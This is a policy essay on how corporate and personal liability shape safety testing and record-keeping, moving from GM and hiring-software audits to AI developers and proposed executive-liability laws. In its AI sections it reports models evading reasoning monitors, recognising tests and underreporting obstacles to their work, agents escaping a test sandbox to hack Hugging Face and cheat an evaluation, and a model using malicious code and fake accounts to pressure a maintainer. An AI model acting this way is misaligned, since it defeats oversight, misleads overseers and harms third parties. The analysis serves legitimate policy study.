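New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of lawyers weighing a duty to publish against the risk of being sued. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring software to get a yearly independent audit of whether the software favours candidates of one sex or race, and to post a summary online.

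For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits of hiring software and 13 notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision. Employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

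Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, described clients who had paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, not published it. The advice makes sense for a company because the fine for a first violation is at most $500, while a published audit showing that the software rejects women more often than men could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Interviews can't show how common this was. Here too, the fines and lawsuits fall on employers.

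### When a written warning forces a company to act

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the same fear can benefit the public. If an employee emails her managers that a product is dangerous, and it later hurts someone, the victims' lawyers can obtain the email through discovery and show that the company knew. The company is then much more likely to lose. Managers who understand this have a reason to investigate as soon as the email arrives, so one email could achieve more than several conversations.

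An employee who had warned her managers aloud could also testify about it later, but they might say they didn't remember. An email establishes what she said and when, and people who read it are also reminded that a jury may see it.

GM's experience suggests that a warning has to reach someone with the power to act on it. In the summer of 2013, GM's lawyers received an outside evaluation warning that the company could face punitive damages, because a plaintiff could argue compellingly that it had done "essentially" nothing about the switch for nine years. Valukas found that the lawyers didn't pass this on to GM's chief lawyer. The recall began about six months later. The warning may have helped bring it about, but Casper's argument implies an immediate response.

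Counting such cases wouldn't show how often Casper is right, because the warnings that become well known are the ones that failed to prevent harm. When a company heeds an email and fixes the product, there may be no accident or lawsuit, so nobody outside the company hears of the warning.

A warning can also produce the wrong precaution. In reply to Casper, a railway engineer described an email pointing out that drivers could sound a train's horn more quietly than the rules required. According to the engineer, new trains now have louder horns, which annoy everyone living near the line and save no lives, but spare the lawyers an argument in court. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a company might discourage speculative emails even if it has nothing to hide. It also shows how Casper's effect can weaken itself, because the more a written warning can hurt a company, the more the company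 gains by teaching its staff not to write any.

### When a record protects and when it convicts

Companies can't simply stop keeping records, because many legal defences depend on them. In *The Documentation Paradox*, a July 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Patrick Meson, a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, argued that a company's legal protection increasingly depends on the quality of its records. Directors accused of neglecting their duty to supervise a company defend themselves with minutes and reports. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a safe harbour to companies that can show they followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks.

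A test report can help or hurt an executive, depending on what she does next. Suppose the chief executive's laboratory trial finds that her model can help a novice make a virus. Her defence can begin with that report if she adds safeguards and repeats the trial before releasing the model, but the report may be the prosecutor's best evidence if she releases the model unchanged.

| What the record shows | If liability depends on what she knew | If liability depends on her position |
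|---|---|---|
| She found the danger and fixed it | Proves she knew, but also that she acted | Evidence that she used her authority |
| She found the danger and ignored it | Supplies the proof of knowledge | Makes prosecution and a harsher sentence more likely |
| She found the danger and judged it acceptable | Proves she knew, and may anger a jury | Depends on whether the judgment looks reasonable |
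| She never looked | Hard to convict, unless she was wilfully blind | No defence |

The egg producers in *DeCoster* belong in the first row for what they did in Maine and the second for what they did in Iowa.

Cases are hard to judge when the executive fixed only part of the danger or her experts disagreed. A record of the disagreement might show that she considered the question carefully, or that she picked the answer she liked. She can improve her position by recording her reasons before anyone is hurt, since a court will be suspicious of reasons that appear only afterwards.

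Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff in a US federal court can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. But most courts still admit the investigation that led to the repair, so finding out what went wrong is more likely to create evidence against the company than fixing the product is.

Meson's own remedy could make records less useful to outsiders. He points out that AI notetakers now produce transcripts and summaries that nobody decided to create and that may contradict the official minutes. He recommends that companies decide in advance which version is the record and routinely delete what the law doesn't require them to keep. He warns that careless deletion got Google punished in the Epic case. Even a lawful version of this policy favours the account the company is prepared to defend, and remarks like an engineer's worried aside in a meeting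 would disappear.

### Testing under privilege

An executive who wants to know about a danger without leaving evidence of it can have lawyers commission a test. The law firm hires the laboratory under a contract stating that the work will help the firm give legal advice. The laboratory reports to the lawyers, who limit who sees the results. If a court accepts the arrangement, attorney-client privilege covers the report. If the company expects to be sued, a related rule, work-product protection, may also cover material prepared for the lawsuit.

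Under the *Upjohn* rule, this hides the laboratory's written analysis and the lawyers' discussion of it but not the underlying facts. Those facts can be hard to get even without privilege. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng) describes how plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI and other automated systems can't get access to a system until they show why they need it, which they often can't do without access.

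Privilege can fail if the company would have needed the investigation anyway. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm direct an investigation by the security company Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. Other courts protect investigations more readily. In a 2014 case about the military contractor KBR, a federal appeals court in Washington held that an internal investigation is privileged if getting legal advice was "one of the significant purposes".

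Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) discusses a fraud defendant who used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents and then gave them to his lawyers. The judge held that the documents were not privileged.

They also describe a case in which music publishers suing Anthropic had investigators test how its model responded to prompts. The court accepted that prompts designed by lawyers reflect the lawyers' thinking and deserve protection. But once the publishers planned to use the investigation as evidence, they had to hand over every prompt their investigators and witnesses had used, including the ones that hadn't worked. A company that tests its own model ten times under privilege would face the same problem if it wanted to show a jury only the nine reassuring results.

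The crime-fraud exception removes privilege, but an embarrassing research result is not enough to trigger it. The test that D.C. Superior Court applied requires probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with wrongdoing and misused the advice. Privilege would probably still cover a chief executive's question about whether she may lawfully release a risky model, but it would be much less likely to cover a question about how to keep a bad result from a regulator that has demanded it.

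Whether privilege encourages testing depends on the liability rule. Suppose the chief executive in the worked example faces a penalty of 100 whether or not she knew of the danger. When a test report made harm easier to trace to her, her expected loss was 2.1 with testing and 2.0 without, so she didn't test. If privilege were certain to keep the report secret, her expected loss with testing would fall back to 1.1. She would test if she thought privilege had a better than 10% chance of holding, because each extra 10 percentage points lowers that loss by 0.1.

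Now suppose the penalty is 100 if she knew and 10 if she didn't. Even if privilege hid her knowledge completely and so limited her penalty to 10, she still wouldn't have a reason to test. Her expected loss from testing and fixing would be 0.1 + 10% × (5 + 5% × 10), or 0.65, compared with 0.2 if she stayed ignorant.

Legal privilege also has a practical drawback that these numbers don't measure. It holds better when fewer people see a report, but engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about. To keep the biology trial privileged, the chief executive might have to withhold the details from the team that builds the model's safeguards.

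### What lawyers add to an investigation

Lawyers can also improve an investigation. Valukas and his firm interviewed hundreds of witnesses and searched millions of documents in under three months, and GM published the result. Few engineering departments could have questioned their own superiors and the company's lawyers as thoroughly.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in a brief that lawyers who review drafts make them more accurate, for example by stopping one employee's guess from appearing as the company's conclusion. Jenner & Block, where Valukas worked when he exposed GM's wording rules, helped write the brief. The brief's position is consistent with Valukas's if a lawyer asks researchers to state how sure they are, but not if he asks them to leave findings out.

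Lawyers may hear about a danger before the engineers do, because they read the claims of people who have been hurt. At GM this information didn't reliably reach the engineers, although ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, written for company lawyers, objects that Valukas blamed the lawyers unfairly. A large carmaker gets claims about every part of its cars, and a slow rise in claims about one part may look like a pattern only in hindsight. The article still recommends a documented process for telling safety engineers what outside lawyers learn.

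Lawsuits against GM did eventually bring the cause to light. According to Tim Murphy, who chaired a congressional inquiry into the recall, an investigator for the family of a woman killed in a Chevrolet Cobalt took two ignition switches apart and compared them. GM hadn't done that in more than seven years of investigating. So although company liability gave GM's staff a reason to write less, it also led the family's lawyers to look harder than GM had.

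### Whose liability shaped these records

GM settled with NHTSA over the late recall for $35 million, which was then the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. The regulator released GM's directors, officers and employees from civil penalties for the delay. In 2015, GM paid another $900 million to settle a federal criminal case in which prosecutors charged no individuals. The Google judgments were against the company. The District of Columbia is suing Meta and Instagram, not their executives, and New York fines employers.

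CNN reports that a few GM employees mentioned fear of retaliation and others worried about delaying a new car. Those fears concerned their careers and would have existed without any liability law. To isolate the effect of personal liability, researchers would need to compare the records of companies that faced similar lawsuits but whose executives faced different personal risks, and none of these cases allows that comparison.

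Company liability gives everyone in a company the same reason to write less down. Personal liability might do more than add to this caution, because it gives them conflicting interests. An engineer who could be blamed personally has a reason to put her warning in an email, since it proves that she reported the danger. The email also proves that the executive who received it was warned, so the executive may prefer a phone call.

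An executive also can't count on the company's lawyers to protect her. Privilege belongs to the company, and in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985) the US Supreme Court explained that new managers may waive it even for their predecessors' conversations with the company's lawyers. If the chief executive has lawyers commission the biology trial and then ignores the result, a later board that wants leniency can hand the report to prosecutors without her consent.

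## AI companies: their danger tests and their executives' legal exposure

AI companies regularly publish damaging findings about their own products, in language that GM told its engineers to avoid. So far they have done so under laws that penalize companies but rarely expose executives to personal liability. Several politicians now want to make executives personally liable more often, so it matters how much evidence the companies produce today and how each proposal would affect it.

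### What the companies test, and who sees the results

Leading developers test whether their models can hack or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also test for deception and attempts to escape human control. Each company's safety framework sets out the dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that these frameworks treat help with biological and chemical weapons as a threshold the companies' models are approaching.

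The public sees the results mainly in a system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are awkward for a company to publish, because all of a model's good results are less reassuring if it can recognise tests.

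Some outsiders see more than the public does. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on biology before its release, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Anthropic's models. But the AI company usually decides what outsiders can test and for how long. A system card describes the tests the company ran, so a reader can't tell which other tests its staff proposed.

Testing AI models for hacking can cause the harm it is meant to measure, a risk that virology exams don't carry. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. According to Slabe, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that around 700 agents took part. An executive who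 could go to prison for her agents' hacking would therefore have two reasons to cancel such a test, since it might cause the crime as well as document that the agents were capable of it. She would also have a good reason to spend more on containing the test.

OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August. Anthropic searched its past test runs and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. In a Lawfare analysis cited by Slabe, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

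### Three state laws, and who pays under them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that build the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies may cut trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years.

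The company pays the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a large developer to give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. At least once a quarter, the developer must share these reports with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If the head of biosecurity in the earlier example reports that her chief executive refused to pay for the lab trial, the rest of the leadership will hear of it, and any future prosecutor will have a date by which they knew.

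New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Experience with signed accounts suggests that an outside check may reveal more than a signature would.

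California's law doesn't require any executive to certify that the company's safety reports are true. All three laws had passed by October 2026, when Tsetis wrote that no law yet held the people at the top personally accountable. He contrasted this with financial reporting, where an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally responsible.

### The signature that California dropped

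California came close to requiring such a signature two years before SB 53 took effect. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions would have required developers of the largest models to file a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the results of testing for them, and assess the risk that the company's safeguards would be insufficient.

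The text was fairly demanding because it required an officer to describe test results, which she couldn't do if nobody had run the test. Its weakness was that a signer commits perjury only if she knows or believes that her statement is false. An officer who had seen only a reassuring summary from her staff could have signed in good faith, much as a chief executive can rely on sub-certifications from her managers.

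The start-up investor Y Combinator and other opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their models. Wiener answered that an honest mistake isn't perjury. In August 2024 he removed the criminal penalty for perjury anyway, but still required a senior officer to sign. He said that opponents had misrepresented the penalty and that a civil one was enough to deter companies from lying to the government.

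Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Wiener then wrote SB 53 without the signed certificate. Because the certificate requirement never became law in California, it's unknown whether it would have made companies test more. The debate over it was about whether honest developers would go to prison, not about its effect on testing.

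### What prosecutors would have to prove today

The Hugging Face attack shows how little the existing criminal law covers. The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that a prosecutor must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't use the Act, as it stands, to bring a charge.

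The same gap exists in other fields. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing, an illegal market tactic, is lawful, and then does it extensively. The people who built and supervised the agent may have been careless not to catch the error, but carelessness isn't enough to convict an individual under the law against spoofing.

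Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks ignorance is becoming harder to claim, because only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it hadn't known agents could do this. If courts agreed, OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face incident would also put its competitors' chief executives on notice, even if they chose not to test their own agents.

I doubt this would help a prosecutor much. Wilful blindness requires belief in a high probability, and knowing that agents sometimes break out is not the same as knowing that this agent probably will. But Kajunju's argument gives companies a reason to disclose less if they expect their reports to be read as confessions. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the summer's events, they would read like an indictment that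 included a confession.

### Three proposals from autumn 2026

By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to amend the hacking statute (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes its terms. People or companies that operate an AI agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Liability would be both criminal and civil, and both the federal government and state attorneys general could prosecute.

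Under the bill, an operator's liability would depend on what she knows, so she may prefer not to investigate what her agent does. A developer could be liable if she "should have known", so she would gain much less from ignorance, and she would have a defence if she tested, found the capability and added reasonable safeguards. The rule for developers is close to the kind of negligence rule that Shavell found encourages testing.

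Murphy has said executives could face jail. But most developers are companies, so to imprison a chief executive, a prosecutor would probably need evidence of her own part in the failure. The best evidence would be a document showing that someone had warned her. So a bill that treats "knew" and "should have known" alike could in practice fall harder on executives who knew, as the food and drug cases suggest.

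Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed in September to punish companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. Liability would extend to any company with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), though his office did not release the proposal's full text. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that the state could also suspend a company's business in Florida, and that Uthmeier plans to seek the law in the legislative session that begins in March.

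None of those penalties falls on an executive. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier acknowledged he can't jail a company, and said his office was examining how involved executives were in what chatbots did and how much they knew about it. An executive who had read her safety team's warnings would find it harder to deny knowing than one who hadn't.

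The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose the heaviest sentences. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Anyone who tried to violate or get around either could receive up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says a company could receive the corporate death penalty. It also compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

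The ban also covers systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as subverting commands to shut down. A company's own evaluation could therefore prove that it had already built something illegal. If the law were enforced only through such evaluations, an executive would have a strong reason not to run them. According to Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise the removal of any it found. This would partly solve the problem, because an executive who expects the government to run the test gains little by skipping it. How well this works would depend on whether the department could test as thoroughly as the companies do.

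The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

Some other bills would secure evidence without threatening executives. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That would increase company liability, with the same mixed effects on records seen at GM and Meta.

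### The argument over personal liability

Tsetis expects personal liability to make executives more vigilant. He also notes that people choose whether to buy a supplement, but AI is being built into power grids, hospitals and schools, where it can hurt people who never chose to use it. He leaves open whether liability should be civil or criminal.

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes strict liability for companies that build highly capable, general and autonomous AI systems, with safe harbours for weaker or narrower ones. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Gross negligence can include failing to run a test that any sensible developer would have run, so an executive who chose not to know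 about a danger would have less protection under this rule than under one that required actual knowledge.

Slabe makes the best-argued case for prosecuting companies rather than executives. He proposes an offence modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. A company would be guilty if its AI system caused serious harm, unless it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. He rejects strict criminal liability because it could deter useful work along with reckless work, and because convicting careful companies would make a conviction mean less.

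The burden of proof is the important part of Slabe's proposal for producing evidence. It would fall on the company, so one that had run no tests, or kept no records of them, would have nothing to show the court. Britain considered a similar rule for senior bankers but dropped it before the regime began. The rule should encourage companies to test, but it does not change an executive's own interests. She may still prefer to let the company risk a conviction after she has left than to delay a launch that determines her bonus. Slabe expects a conviction to harm officers' careers and reputations, but also expects convictions to be rare.

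He isn't opposed to punishing individuals. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws under which officers can go to prison for up to 25 years. He argues for a company offence partly because of the weakness Petrin saw in knowledge-based rules: there may be no guilty mind to find. Just Security similarly argues that the unpredictability of AI systems may shield the people who develop them.

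Other opponents object to any new AI liability. At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted his plan, Republican colleagues stressed the danger of falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The day before, AI executives had signed a voluntary White House commitment to internal controls and audits, which President Trump called "morally binding".

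### Investigators want the records

AI companies already have to assume that outsiders will read their files, whatever Congress does. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

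Having to testify is different from being liable. An executive who answers truthfully about her company's safeguards may face no penalty, but anyone who later sues or prosecutes her would want to read what she said under oath about what she knew and when.

Slabe reports that 15 states also asked OpenAI for documents after the Hugging Face attack and that Alabama issued a subpoena. Florida had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read the chats between ChatGPT and a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The state asked for charts naming OpenAI's executives, directors and senior managers on three dates, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Prosecutors may simply want the charts to see whom to interview, though they would also need them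 to charge someone.

On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. The state accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings and hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, especially parents. The suit is the closest the AI industry has come to the personal exposure that Tsetis wants. It is a civil case, so Altman isn't facing prison, and the company may well be able to cover his costs.

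In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Only the companies are defendants, but a lawyer who read the complaint might still advise executives to give fewer interviews about catastrophic risks, and perhaps to write fewer memos about them.

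### Signs of candour and signs of silence

AI companies have made more embarrassing disclosures than one would expect if legal pressure were already silencing them. In October 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, about a British government test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

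That assessment is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because Anthropic couldn't have kept the incident quiet. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test and published its own account the same month. Hugging Face likewise knew that someone had broken into its systems. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in its old test runs are stronger evidence, because nobody had noticed them until the company went looking. The unflattering results in OpenAI's system card are also stronger evidence, because few outsiders could have discovered them.

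OpenAI also published its account of the Hugging Face attack nearly three months after Florida sued Altman by name. The timing suggests that personal exposure doesn't always silence companies, but it can't show how Altman's exposure affected OpenAI. The suit concerns children and consumers, not hacking, and OpenAI faced questions from a victim, two outside research groups and several state governments.

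Some evidence points the other way, most of it from before these lawsuits. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people had started using the model. In December 2025 WIRED reported complaints from people close to OpenAI that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.

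These cases seem to reflect haste and concern for the company's image more than fear of prosecution. No US law threatened executives over safety tests in early 2025, and the Financial Times's sources blamed the race to release models. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model in California, so late reports may have become rarer for a reason unrelated to executives' incentives.

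Companies' own promises also make it harder to isolate the effect of liability. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards could not keep up with a model's capabilities. Under such a promise, a bad test result could halt development even if nobody can sue. An executive who drops a test may be trying to avoid the pause, the publicity or a lawsuit, and she doesn't have to disclose her reason.

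The best-documented accounts of lawyers altering safety research at a technology company still come from Meta's researchers, and they concern social media and virtual reality. So far, no evidence from AI developers isolates the effect of personal liability on testing or disclosure.

### What researchers would need to count

The number of published findings depends on both how dangerous the models are and how frank the companies are, so better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Several measures would help, but researchers would need to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

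| Measure | Possible sign of suppression | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests planned and tests run | Staff drop the tests most likely to bring bad news | Newer tests replaced them |
| Time from result to publication | Bad results take longer than good ones | Bad results need checking, or a fix first |
| Share of tests that lawyers commission | It rises for dangers that a new law covers | The company expects more lawsuits |
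| People who receive the full result | The number falls, or leaves out the chief executive | Details of weapons are too sensitive to circulate |
| Changes between researchers' drafts and the published report | Conclusions become milder while the data stay the same | Reviewers corrected overstatements |

The first measure is the most useful because it can reveal planned tests that were never run. But an executive who knows that someone will compare the plan with the results can easily defeat it by having her staff plan fewer tests. Researchers would therefore need a list of tests that she doesn't control, such as those the company ran on its previous model or those an outside evaluator recommended.

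Finding a comparison group is harder. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they sell them everywhere, so a new federal law would cover all of them on the same day. Researchers could instead compare different dangers within one company. The Hawley-Murphy bill covers hacking but not biology. Suppose a company runs 90% of its planned tests in each field before the law, and afterwards runs 70% of the hacking tests and 85% of the biology tests. The 5-point drop in biology testing suggests that hacking testing would have fallen by as much without the law, perhaps because the company was in a hurry. The law might explain the other 15 points of the 20-point drop in hacking testing.

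Even this wouldn't separate the effect of the executive's liability from that of the company's, because the bill would impose both. To separate them, researchers would need to compare companies that face the same penalties but whose executives face different personal risks, for instance because only some executives can have their legal costs and damages covered. They would also need the companies' test plans from before the law took effect, and a company that expects to be studied or sued may not keep them.

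## Designing executive liability that rewards looking for danger

An executive who wants less evidence of danger can skip tests, run them through lawyers so that the results are legally privileged, or keep vague records. A rule against one of these often pushes her towards another. If tests lose their privilege, for example, she may stop running them. Lawmakers would need several rules at once, and most of the evidence for each comes from industries other than AI.

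### A duty to run the tests

The most direct way to stop an executive from choosing ignorance is to punish her for it. The law would list the tests that a model needs before release, and the chief executive would be personally liable if the company released it without them. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that she suspected a danger. In the worked example, this kind of penalty was the main reason the executive tested. The 2010 egg rule shows that lawmakers can require a safety test that used to be optional.

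Courts already apply a weaker version to manufacturers. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on blame for harm done by AI, cites product cases in which courts treated sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. But this approach only helps once somebody has been hurt and sues.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan suggests a version for executives. A developer's officers and directors would personally have to pay for the harm from a catastrophe it wrongfully caused if it had not regularly employed competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. Ignorance would be no defence, but the penalty would come only after a catastrophe, and no executive could afford to compensate the victims of an epidemic. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone can make developers investigate enough, and concludes that the law must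 directly require them to. A smaller penalty due at launch would be much more certain than one that depends on a catastrophe.

Any list of tests will go out of date. Ramakrishnan also proposes liability for omitting a safety precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. If lawmakers applied this rule to tests, each executive would have to match the tests run by her most careful competitor. Companies could respond by testing less or hiding their methods from each other, so a regulator would still need the power to add tests.

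### Signing for the tests instead of the product

A certificate that lists every test the company planned, every test it ran, all the results, and the reason for each cancellation would be better for an executive to sign than one that says "this model is safe." The list is meant to prevent selective reporting and soft wording. A false entry would also be easier to prove than a false opinion about safety, because whether a test took place is a matter of fact, while nobody can say exactly when "this model is safe" is false.

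Such a certificate, a signed list of planned and completed tests, would have recorded much of what the two sides dispute in a current lawsuit against OpenAI. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, according to the court filings that Ramakrishnan cites.

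A company could keep a bad result off the list by calling the test "exploratory", so the law could require the list to include any run that measures a listed danger, whatever staff call it. The chief executive could rely on a reassuring sub-certification from a manager, so the law could also have the testers attach their own unedited conclusions. Inspectors could compare the list with the company's computer logs. The early Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures offer some support for this rule, but those executives signed a different kind of statement.

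### Credit for finding, reporting and fixing

A lower penalty gives an executive who has found a danger a reason not to hide it. In the worked example, lowering the penalty just for testing failed, so she should have to find the danger, report it by a deadline and fix it to qualify. An outsider should then repeat the test. The lower penalty also has to protect her personally as well as the company.

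Air-safety and pollution programmes have attracted reports by offering leniency, but the pollution violations companies disclosed were mostly minor. An AI company could likewise report dozens of trivial flaws and keep quiet about a serious one. An executive should therefore receive leniency only for the danger she reported, and her report shouldn't count as evidence of general good character.

Critics of leniency worry that it shelters reckless people. An executive could rush out a dangerous model, report the danger a week later, patch it and pay a very small penalty. To prevent this, lawmakers could grant the full penalty reduction only for reports made before release. An executive who reported a danger that emerged later would get a smaller reduction, or none if she had skipped a required test or ignored a warning.

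### Limits on using results in court

Executives fear test reports partly because a jury may read them. According to *Operational Agency*, it is well established that manufacturers' internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible as evidence of what the manufacturers knew. Lawmakers could restrict this use in the hope that staff would test more and write more frankly. US law already does something similar for air crashes. People suing for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence, although they may use its investigators' factual reports.

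This kind of protection harms victims. If someone died from a virus made with a model's help, the company's own laboratory trial might be the family's best evidence that the model could help make such a virus. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that information from tests and audits can help people understand what harmed them and decide whether to sue.

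A narrower limit would hurt victims less. Prosecutors couldn't use the results of a required test against an executive who had reported the danger and fixed it, but they could use them against one who released the model without fixing it. Families could always use the results against the company.

Even then, the company would have reason to fear a bad result. Ramakrishnan explains that even under strict liability, evidence of blame can expose a company to punitive damages. Viscusi's mock jurors set these damages higher when a company had analysed the risk. Lawmakers could rule out punitive damages for dangers that the company found, reported and fixed, while leaving compensation untouched. A company might try to protect its worst emails by attaching them to a test report, so the protection should cover only the report.

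### What published proposals would trade

The US government considered safe harbours for AI in 2024 but didn't adopt one. NTIA had asked for public comments, but few addressed safe harbours. Some commenters doubted that AI companies should get protection when their systems cause harm. Others wanted to protect researchers, and perhaps auditors, who evaluate AI systems in good faith. NTIA called for a thorough examination of the options, with input from the people affected.

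In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies and undergo yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from a model that escaped during internal use. If a certifying body proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. That risk would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

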